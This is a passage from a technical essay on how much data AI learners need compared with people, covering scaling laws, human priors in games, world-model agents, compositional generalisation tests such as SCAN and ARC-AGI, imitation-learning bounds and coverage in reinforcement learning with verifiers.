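|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, existing set of training runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own training runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel's figure of about 10 is therefore a little high. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply that a model only 20 times as large, which would match his count of synapses, would need about a quarter of the data.

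The calculation assumes a model that makes the best use of its training computation, and many models don't. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on much more data than this would require. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) mentions ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give a model term of 0.173 and a data term of 0.031. Unlimited parameters would then cut the data needed by a factor of about 175, to 91 billion tokens. So for small models, size explains far more of the gap than Patel's figure suggests, but 91 billion tokens is still over 400 times the number of words in his estimate of a childhood.

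To test what happens when data are scarce, Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens, close to Patel's figure for a childhood. Contrary to the formula, making the models larger soon stopped helping. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it fitted the training text too closely. Results improved when they used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, and when they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well, even with unlimited computation. In a separate test on mathematical text, averaging the predictions of models trained on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion.

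If the savings from size and from better training multiplied in full, a model that started with the best balance of size and data would need about 40 times less data. That would still leave a gap of over 1,000-fold, even at the low end of Patel's range.

### What players bring to a new game

One can accept most of these numbers and still deny that current models lack some basic principle of learning. On this view, people have better priors and practise in their imagination, and AI companies have had little reason to use less data while text was easy to get. Kim and colleagues' results fit the last point. The usual strength of weight decay had been copied from one training recipe to the next, and they found a much better value for scarce data when they looked for one. They also cite estimates that web text grows by only 3% a year while computation for training language models grows fourfold,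 so companies will have more reason to look for such improvements.

The best evidence on priors comes from Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a simple game in which a character has to fetch a key and reach a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and enemies. They then changed its appearance to remove cues that people normally use, while keeping the rules and the shortest route the same. (In one version they changed how the ladders worked instead.) For each version they recruited 120 people online, gave them no explanation of the goal, and timed them:

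| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Dangers look pleasant, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
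| Objects are plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues are masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went for the key first. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door. When all the visual cues were masked, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

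To check whether the altered games were just harder to process visually, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Plain blocks, decoys and misleading backgrounds made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as much practice when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because it used a convolutional network, which has a built-in bias towards treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears. That simple bias had apparently nearly halved the practice the agent needed.

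These results weaken Sutskever's argument from mathematics and programming. Video games are newer than either, and people learn them quickly, but in this game much of their speed came from what they already knew about objects. Infants have a basic idea of objects by two months. Skill in a new field is therefore poor evidence that people learn without priors.

The masking experiment shows that priors matter a great deal, but not how much of the gap would remain without any. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. Masking the cues in the larger game slowed people by a factor of 11. If the same factor applied to the small game, people would still be about 120 times as efficient as the agent. However, even in the fully masked game, people knew which way was down, what the arrow keys did and that games have goals. Dubey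 and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they found extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

Priors can also mislead people. In another game, 30 players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the robot had to reach the princess, and ended the game by going straight to her. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much. The players made a mistake similar to that of the language models that recommended walking to the car wash.

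### Practice in imagination

A learner can also get more out of its experience by practising in its head. In AI, this requires a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. An agent can then try out actions inside the world model, where mistakes use computation but do no real damage.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this approach on 26 Atari games. Its agent learned a world model that predicted the results of its actions, and before each move it used the model to search through several options. It then trained itself to choose the moves that the search had selected. It also used its latest world model to learn more from old experience. After the equivalent of two hours of play per game, its median score was 1.29, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of a human player.

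It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, but in some others it scored far below it. In Private Eye it scored about 100, where the human scored almost 70,000, and in Seaquest about 2,000 to the human's 42,000. Private Eye gives few rewards, and a player has to explore for a long time to find them. Practice in imagination helps an agent learn from a reward it has found, but helps much less in finding the first one. People can use what they already know about keys, doors and detectives to find it.

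Minecraft, a game of digging and building in a large random world, is a harder test. *Dreamer*, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to find diamonds from scratch without human data or a specially designed course of training. It practiced for up to 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours at the game's usual 20 steps a second. Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes.

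*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a successor, Dreamer 4, that was trained without playing the real game. It learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model. In 1,000 hour-long tests, it made an iron pickaxe, an important step towards finding diamonds, 29% of the time. A model that had first learned a lot from images and text, and then only imitated the recordings, did so 11% of the time. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of the tests. That is impressive for an agent that had never played, but the recordings amounted to more than a year of full-time play.

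In one phase of training, Hafner and colleagues used both coverage and distribution matching. The part of the agent that chose actions learned to imitate sequences in which a player completed one of 20 useful tasks, and these sequences made up half of the training mixture. The part that predicted the game learned only from sequences drawn evenly from all the recordings. If it had seen mostly successes, it would have predicted success too often, which is the calibration problem that balanced classes cause.

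In another test, Dreamer 4 was trained on videos of all three of Minecraft's worlds, but with records of which keys the players were pressing in only one of them. In the other two, its predictions still improved by about 76% to 80% as much as they would have with key records for every world. But when the training data left out those two worlds, its predictions for at least one of them were poor. So once the model had seen a world, it could apply most of what it had learned elsewhere about the effects of actions. This could make coverage much easier for developers, because video is easier to collect than records of what people were doing with the controls.

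Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with all of Waymo's data, because the teenager also has life experience. But he argues that people learn more efficiently even when that experience is counted. In his view, no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive well from 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he says, somebody would have done it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

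One possible answer is that the resulting model would be too large for a car's computer. This is plausible, since a small model may need many times as much data as a large one. But it doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated such a learner in a driving simulator, with the model running in a data centre. A demonstration might be very expensive, and companies may have had better uses for the money. Even so, Byrnes seems right that something is missing. Researchers can name several likely ingredients but have not yet combined them into a learner like the teenager.

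### Practice and its price

The implications for coverage depend on why people need less data. If the reason is mostly general knowledge picked up in childhood, training a model on a wide range of ordinary experience might give it the same advantage, and developers could leave out many rare cases. If people have a better way of learning, more data of any kind is an expensive substitute that developers will need until someone finds that better way. The evidence suggests that both contribute.

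People also need practice. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it is impossible to get good at most things without it, and that a law partner in her fifties will reliably outperform trainees. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy before each game, but the plan is useless by about the fifth minute.

Reed therefore thinks that better sample efficiency would not remove the need to use AI systems in the real world. For most kinds of work, he says, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job, and even a learner that is a thousand times as efficient learns nothing without data. This assumes that nothing transfers from other tasks. Even at a transfer rate of $t=0.001$, a billion examples of other tasks are worth a million of this one, so Reed's conclusion follows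 only if $t$ is close to zero. That may well be true for a task that depends on what opponents or customers will do, as his board game does, but it is not true for a teenager's first drive, since she already understands roads, speed and other people.

People don't rely on transfer either when mistakes would be very harmful. Airline pilots are as good at learning from a few examples as anyone else, but they still train by distribution coverage, practising engine failures in simulators far more often than engines fail in flight.

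Inefficient training can also be a good investment. Patel points out that no person could live long enough to read every public code repository before starting work as a programmer, but a company can train a model this way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. An industry now sells expert-written examples for this purpose. The argument works best for common tasks. Suppose training a model on one kind of case costs $100,000, and the model is used for a billion sessions. If the case comes up once in a thousand sessions, the training costs 10 cents per use. If it comes up once in ten million, the training costs $1,000 per use, and is worth paying for only if it saves more than that in mistakes. A learner that needed a hundredth of the data could reduce this to about $10, so human sample efficiency would make a large difference to whether developers could afford to cover rare cases,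 but not common ones.

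## Can a learner handle new combinations without practising each one?

As with driving scenarios, familiar parts combine in too many ways for a learner to practise every case, even if it needed only one example of each. Six slots with ten possible parts each make $10^6$, or a million, combinations. But each example shows six parts at once, so covering the parts is cheap:

| What the examples have to show | Number | Examples needed, at least |
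|---|---|---|
| Every part in its slot | 60 | 10 |
| Every pair of parts | 1,500 | 100 |
| Every full combination | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Which row applies depends on how the parts combine. If each part always contributes the same thing, and the learner knows how to put the contributions together, ten examples may be enough. If the learner sees only a total and has to work out the contributions, it needs at least 55. If parts interact in pairs, as ice and a sharp bend do, the learner has to see the pairs or know a rule for them. The learner has to practise all million combinations only if each one follows its own rule.

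Small error rates on individual parts also add up. If its mistakes are independent, a learner that handles each part correctly 99% of the time gets all six right 94% of the time. At 90% per part, that falls to 53%.

### People and invented words

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum tested people on handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. Each person saw one drawing of a character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from that alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, a standard deep network 13.5%, and a program that described each character as a series of pen strokes 3.3%. The program had learned from 30 other alphabets which strokes are common and how they join, so a new character was mostly a new arrangement of parts it knew. People also know a lot about pen strokes before they see a new alphabet.

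*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a related experiment in which people saw one example of a new kind of shape and drew more of the same kind. The drawings varied a lot but shared striking features, which suggests that people could infer from one example what could change and what had to stay the same.

Language allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can invent both the words and the rules. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed people 14 example instructions in an invented language and asked them to carry out 10 new ones. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words acted on the words around them. "Dax fep" meant three red circles, "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red,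 because "kiki" reverses the order. These examples are enough to work out "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which is blue, green, red, green.

The 25 participants gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. Random guessing would get a two-circle answer right 2.8% of the time. These figures exclude five people who failed attention checks and the answers of anyone who hadn't first learned the relevant examples. About a quarter of the mistakes came from treating every word as the name of a colour.

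A separate group of 29 people had to guess what such instructions meant without any examples. Most (17) gave each word one colour, kept the colours in the order of the words and never used the same colour for two words. People therefore seem to have strong expectations about how words combine, much as they do about ladders and keys in a video game.

### Networks that could not "jump twice"

Neural networks did much worse on SCAN, an earlier test from Lake and Baroni's (2017) *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 words. The correct response to "jump twice" is JUMP JUMP, and the correct response to "jump left" is to turn left and then jump. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the others.

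When Lake and Baroni withheld a random fifth of the commands from training, the best network got 99.8% of them right. A network trained on only 2% of all commands got about 54% of new ones right, and one trained on 4% got about 93%. Memorising would have scored much lower, since almost every test command was new.

They then systematically withheld every command that combined "jump" with other words. The networks still saw "jump" by itself, and they saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network scored 1.2% on the withheld commands, such as "jump twice". "Jump" made up about a tenth of all training examples, so rarity does not explain the low score.

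The same test with "turn left" gave a score of 90%, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left". But one network that got "jump right and turn left twice" right got "jump right and turn left" wrong, a mistake that someone following the rule would be unlikely to make. The networks also failed on commands that needed more actions than any in training, where the best one scored 20.8%. Giving that network the number of actions to produce raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping too early caused only some of its errors.

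Adding a few combined examples to the training data fixed most of the failure. SCAN's grammar allows 7,706 commands that combine "jump" with something else. With 8 of these in the training data, the network got 38.3% of the others right. With 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32, about one in 240, it got 88.4%.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply, argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. One weakness is that nothing in the original training data showed that "jump" behaves like "walk", and Lake and Baroni granted that this might be too obscure for a network to infer. But according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks failed to learn the rules even in a later version that only rearranged familiar words, as in "jump around right". Convolutional networks did better, but their errors weren't systematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of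 the rules either.

### Practice at learning languages

In their 2023 study, Lake and Baroni used an ordinary network but changed its training. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 100,000 episodes. Each episode had its own invented language, with some example instructions and some new ones to carry out. The examples were part of the input, and the network's parameters stayed fixed during testing, so it had to work out each new language from the examples alone. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn.

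On the language that people had learned, the network answered 82.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for people. On longer answers, it scored 77.8%, compared with 72.5% for people. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate. When it always gave its most probable answer, the network from the best of ten training runs got every question right, which is a better sign of its ability.

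The method also solved the part of SCAN that had defeated the earlier networks. This time, each practice episode shuffled the meanings of the words, so the network kept having to learn them afresh:

| Withheld SCAN commands | Score after ordinary training | Score after practice with changing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 100% | 99.98% |
| Combinations with "jump" | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "around right" | 48.9% | 99.96% |
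| Combinations with "opposite right" | 0% | 99.9% |

Both columns are for the same type of transformer, so the difference comes from the practice. But the practised network scored 0% on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, and 0% on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if the new episode's questions are unlike its examples. The method doesn't by itself prepare a network for new kinds of episode.

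With this approach, the training data has to cover kinds of task rather than individual cases. In the practice languages, the words for colours alone could have 25,200 different sets of meanings, and each of the three other words could have any of hundreds of definitions, which makes trillions of possible languages. The network practised on 100,000 of them, far less than a millionth, and could then learn others of the same kind. The transfer rate $t$ was high from one language to any other in the family, but almost zero to longer sequences. The result refutes the claim that networks need an example of every combination, but a developer still has to think of every kind of task that matters.

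People may depend on similar practice. Children get better at learning words as they grow, and they spend years at school learning to combine symbols in mathematics. Lake and Baroni suggest that this experience may make children better at combining, though they don't claim that children learn from anything like 100,000 invented grammars.

The same question applies to language models when they learn from examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In an experiment with colours and animals, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that a network could learn this way after practising on many tasks. The network handled combinations that were missing from its examples and, like people, learned better when examples of the same kind were grouped together. Ordinary text may give language models similar practice,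 since a novel or a manual often introduces names and rules that hold only in that document. If so, a model should learn well from prompts that resemble its training text, but it may fail on an unfamiliar kind of task.

### Puzzles built to be new

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, tests this directly. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules combine familiar concepts such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. People take about 30 seconds on average per puzzle in the first version and five minutes in the second.

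Language models eventually became good at both, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, doubts that they did so purely by working out new rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. If the secret test puzzles resemble the public ones, this practice would cover the possible puzzles so densely that the model would have little left to work out. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' numerical code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC material, which has been public for years, but weak evidence that it included millions of practice puzzles.

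The third version, released in March 2026, makes this kind of practice harder. It consists of small games on a grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. The 110 secret games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on their first attempt.

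For each level that a model finishes, its score is roughly

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a person needs}}{\text{actions the model needs}}\right)^2,$$

so a model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. The test stops a model after about five times the human number, which would earn 4%. In March, the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. They therefore weren't just slow, but failed to finish most levels.

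Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to the model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on an adapted setup, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and 70.3% on the standard one, according to an ARC Prize figure that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

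In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Neither change gives the model any information about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play worse, so the adapted score seems the fairer measure of how well the model learns a new game. The standard score is a better guide to how well it plays when it has to manage its own memory.

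### How much was practice?

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of this success came from practice on similar games, and ARC Prize doesn't say whether OpenAI trained Astra on such games. If the secret games stayed secret, Astra can't simply have memorised them. But a company could have built thousands of its own puzzle games after seeing the public ones. Its model would then have practised the kind of task it was tested on, as Lake and Baroni's network did.

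Other models' scores suggest that skill at one kind of new puzzle carries over poorly to another. On ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the second version of ARC-AGI and 2.55% on the third. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from July, scores 92.5% and 7.78%. Memory explains some of that gap, but most of it would remain even if the scores on the third version tripled. If these models had learned a general skill of finding rules in anything unfamiliar, they should have done better on the third version's games.

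Help from engineers doesn't always work in new games either. Researchers wrote software to guide models through three of the public games and then tried it on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the software raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one unseen game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system whose workings are more open. It ran an openly available language model without internet access. Its agents try short series of actions in each game and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. The system was not trained on the test games, yet it scored 75.56 on their public leaderboard. This shows a model can learn a good deal about a new game from context and notes alone. However, Frieder designed the procedure for these games,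 and one of the entries chosen for each contest used a model he had trained further by reinforcement learning.

Astra's result would still be meaningful even if it had practised in this way, because it had to discover the rules of each new game and did so in fewer moves than most people. Human players also draw on earlier experience, since they know about objects, gravity and games. It is unclear how far Astra's skill extends beyond small games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of neural networks, calls the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but says the key unknown is how robust its ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

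### Ten out of ten

A model can solve a puzzle once without having found the rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces 1,600 new grid puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids that follow the same rule. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

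If its mistakes had been spread at random over all the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles ($0.635^{10}$). So it seems to have learned the full rule for some puzzles and, for many others, a partial rule that worked on only some grids. A tester who tried one grid per puzzle couldn't tell a full rule from a partial one.

Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the strongest models might do much better. They also report no human scores for the new puzzles. People might not be perfect either. If mistakes were independent, someone who got 80.7% of answers right, as people did with the invented language, would get ten out of ten only 12% of the time.

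More examples of each rule helped a lot. A tiny network, trained from scratch on the three examples for each puzzle, fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples for each, it fully solved 58%, more than any of the large models, which were given three. As with "jump", a learner that fails to learn a rule from a few examples may learn it, or something close to it, from a few dozen.

### Finding the combinations that fail

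A developer who can't test a million combinations would like to know which ones need extra examples. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, try to predict this from inside the model. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If two directions are at right angles, the network can read one without disturbance from the other. At 60 degrees, half the strength of one concept shows up in a simple reading of the other. Lu and colleagues measure the interference in a set of $n$ directions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ as

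$$\max_i\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ne i}\left|\cos(a_i,a_j)\right|,$$

where $\cos(a_i,a_j)$ is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The calculation needs examples of the separate concepts but none of the combination. With six slots of ten parts, it requires only the 1,500 angles between pairs, which give a score for each of the million combinations.

In tests on small networks trained on different shares of SCAN's commands, interference predicted which commands a network would get wrong better than counts of how often the words appeared, or appeared together, in 11 of 13 settings. None of these predictors was strong, with the largest correlation being 0.28 in absolute value for interference and 0.14 for the counts.

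Lu and colleagues then gave real language models two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, still failed on 78% of the combined questions. It failed on about 87% of the questions that the method ranked as riskiest, averaged over shorter and longer lists. The method beat random picking only after the researchers removed patterns that came from the type of question, which they had identified by looking at plots. Without that step, the correlation between interference and failure had the wrong sign.

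For these language models, Lu and colleagues didn't compare interference with counts from the training text. They did test, in small networks, whether the training data alone determine which combinations fail. They kept 75 networks trained on the same SCAN commands, with only the random seed changed. For each network, they ranked the predictions from all 75 networks' geometries from worst to best. The predictions from a network's own geometry ranked 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. The effect is small, but it means that even a complete count of the training data would not fully predict which combinations a particular network will get wrong.

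## Can reinforcement learning reach situations the data left out?

Suppose a developer trains a model to steer by copying recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of a car that has drifted towards the edge. Eventually the model drifts a little, into a situation the recordings barely cover, so it steers badly and drifts further. Even recordings that perfectly match the situations the driver meets can miss the ones the model gets into through its own mistakes.

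Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can cost. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the model departs from the expert in a fraction $e$ of the situations that the expert meets. Then the model's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

$$T^2e.$$

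With $e=0.001$ and $T=100$, the limit is 10. If a mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the limit would be 0.1.

In the worst case, all the risk of going wrong falls on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of an error there, and a model that never recovers then gets all 100 steps wrong, so the expected number of wrong steps is 10. If the model is equally likely to go wrong at every step, the expected number is about 5. About 90% of its runs would still contain no mistake, so a developer who watched only a few might not notice the problem.

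Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in which the expert labels the situations that the learner reaches. First the expert drives and the model learns from the recordings. Then the model drives, and the expert marks the right action for each moment. The developer adds these moments to the data, retrains the model on everything and repeats the cycle. After roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of the models has an extra cost of at most about

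$$uTe,$$

plus a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of two steps, $u=2$ and the main term is 0.2. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, as when a car goes off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the main term is 10 again.

The comparison overstates DAgger's advantage because $e$ means something different in each bound. For copying, it is the error rate in the expert's situations. For DAgger, it is the error rate in the situations that the successive learners reached, which are more varied and probably harder. If that rate were 0.005, the main term for $u=2$ would be 1. The theorem also assumes unlimited examples in each round. Still, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

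Copying can also do much better than the first bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation and a learner that uses one rule at every step. If the learner's candidate rules include the expert's, the extra loss from copying can also grow in proportion to $T$. The argument counts whole runs instead of steps. Suppose there are about 22,000 candidate rules and 10,000 recorded runs. A rule that matches the expert in every recording will probably have only about a 0.1% chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a new run. Even if every departure ruined all 100 steps, the expected loss would be 0.1, whereas the older analysis of the same data allows 10.

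Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, asking the expert for extra labels can't improve on this. But they think such labels probably help in practice, and that theories like theirs are too coarse to explain why.

### Exploring and learning from records

Reinforcement learning needs only a score, so it could find situations that no expert has shown, but acting at random is a slow way to find them. For example, an agent might face 20 rooms in a row, each with one door that leads on and one that leads back to the start, with a reward after the last room. If it picks doors at random, it needs about 2 million moves on average to reach the reward.

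An exploration bonus is extra reward for trying something unfamiliar. A common choice is

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent has taken action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. After 100 tries, the bonus has fallen to a tenth of its value after the first. An agent that remembers the rooms and heads for untried doors takes each wrong door at most once, so it finds the reward within 230 moves.

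The bonus makes the agent seek coverage on its own, but counting works only if situations recur. On a real road, almost every moment is new in some detail, so the agent needs a way to judge which moments are alike. If it judges this poorly, it can keep collecting bonuses for watching random noise. Trying everything once is also unacceptable when a single trial could kill someone.

Sometimes the agent can't explore at all, and the developer has only a record of what others did. Let $d(s,a)$ be how often a good policy, or rule for choosing actions, would take action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be how often that pair appears in the record. The classical condition for learning a good policy from fixed data is that

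$$\max_{s,a}\frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C$$

for some finite $C$. The amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to $C$. If a good driver would brake on ice in 1% of all moments, but only 0.01% of the record shows it, then $C$ is at least 100. If the record never shows it, the ratio is infinite, as it was for cows on beaches. (Large networks also need further assumptions about what they can represent.)

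The record doesn't need to contain any good runs. If people started in different rooms and tried both doors, their combined records would include all 40 pairs of room and door. A learner could piece together the whole route from these pairs even if nobody had walked it, whereas copying any one person would fail.

A learner with fixed data should avoid actions that rarely appear in that data, since some of them will look good only by luck, but an agent that can explore has reason to try them because it will soon find out how good they are.

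### One round with a verifier

Language models explore mainly by sampling. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the model writes a group of answers to a question, and a verifier gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version, GRPO, the algorithm then gives each answer the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. It makes answers with positive weights more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

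If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the questions it most needs to learn from.

If the model gives a right answer with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $N$ answers contains at least one right answer is $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p=1/10{,}000$, this is about 0.6% with groups of 64 and about 63% with groups of 10,000. With either group size, the model generates about 10,000 answers on average for each right one.

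Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that some kinds of reinforcement learning amount to ordinary training on the model's own correct answers, with each question weighted according to the algorithm. REINFORCE, the simplest method, weights a question by $p$, the model's probability of answering it correctly, so a question with $p=1/2$ counts 5,000 times as much as one with $p=1/10{,}000$. A newer method, MaxRL, weights it by $1-(1-p)^N$, where $N$ is the number of attempts sampled per question. With $N=64$, the factor falls to about 157. Both methods therefore produce a training distribution that neglects hard questions, REINFORCE much more so. In the paper's mathematics experiments, REINFORCE was more accurate with one attempt, and MaxRL solved more problems when the model had several.

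### Average loss and rare answers

The coverage profile $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is a relaxed form of the density-ratio condition. A partly written answer, unlike a room, can be reached in only one way, so the ratio applies to whole answers. Chen and colleagues measure how often a good answer is at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the reference distribution, rather than requiring the largest ratio to be small.

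The usual measure of pretraining, the average loss, can rank models in the wrong order for this purpose. Suppose every question has one right answer, and compare two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 50% on every question | 100% on 95% of questions, 0.01% on the rest |
| Average loss per answer | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Coverage profile at $N=64$ | 0 | 5% |
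| Questions unsolved after 64 samples | Practically none | About 5% |

Model B has the lower loss, but on the questions it handles badly, 64 samples almost never include a correct answer. The average loss depends on the mean of the log ratio, whereas the coverage profile measures the tail of that ratio.

The loss can also make a model look much worse than it is. If an answer that should appear once in every 1,000 is missing from the training sample, a model may give it zero probability. Its average loss is then infinite, though it misses only 0.1% of answers. When Chen and colleagues trained models to solve problems about networks of points and links, the loss kept getting closer to the ideal during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage was the better predictor of success with $N$ samples. They prove the connection between coverage and success for choosing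 the best of $N$ answers, but for reinforcement learning they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

### Do trained models solve anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. They compared open models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per question, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the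 share of training questions solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering one question correctly and a 2% chance on another, and training changes these to 90% and 0%. Its average success rate rises from 16% to 45% with one attempt per question, but falls from nearly 100% to 50% when it gets 256 attempts and only one has to be correct.

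Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics questions that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them at least one answer had valid reasoning. They also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, but tested this on only two competition problems. Making the trained model's answers more random closed only part of its gap with the base model. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts.

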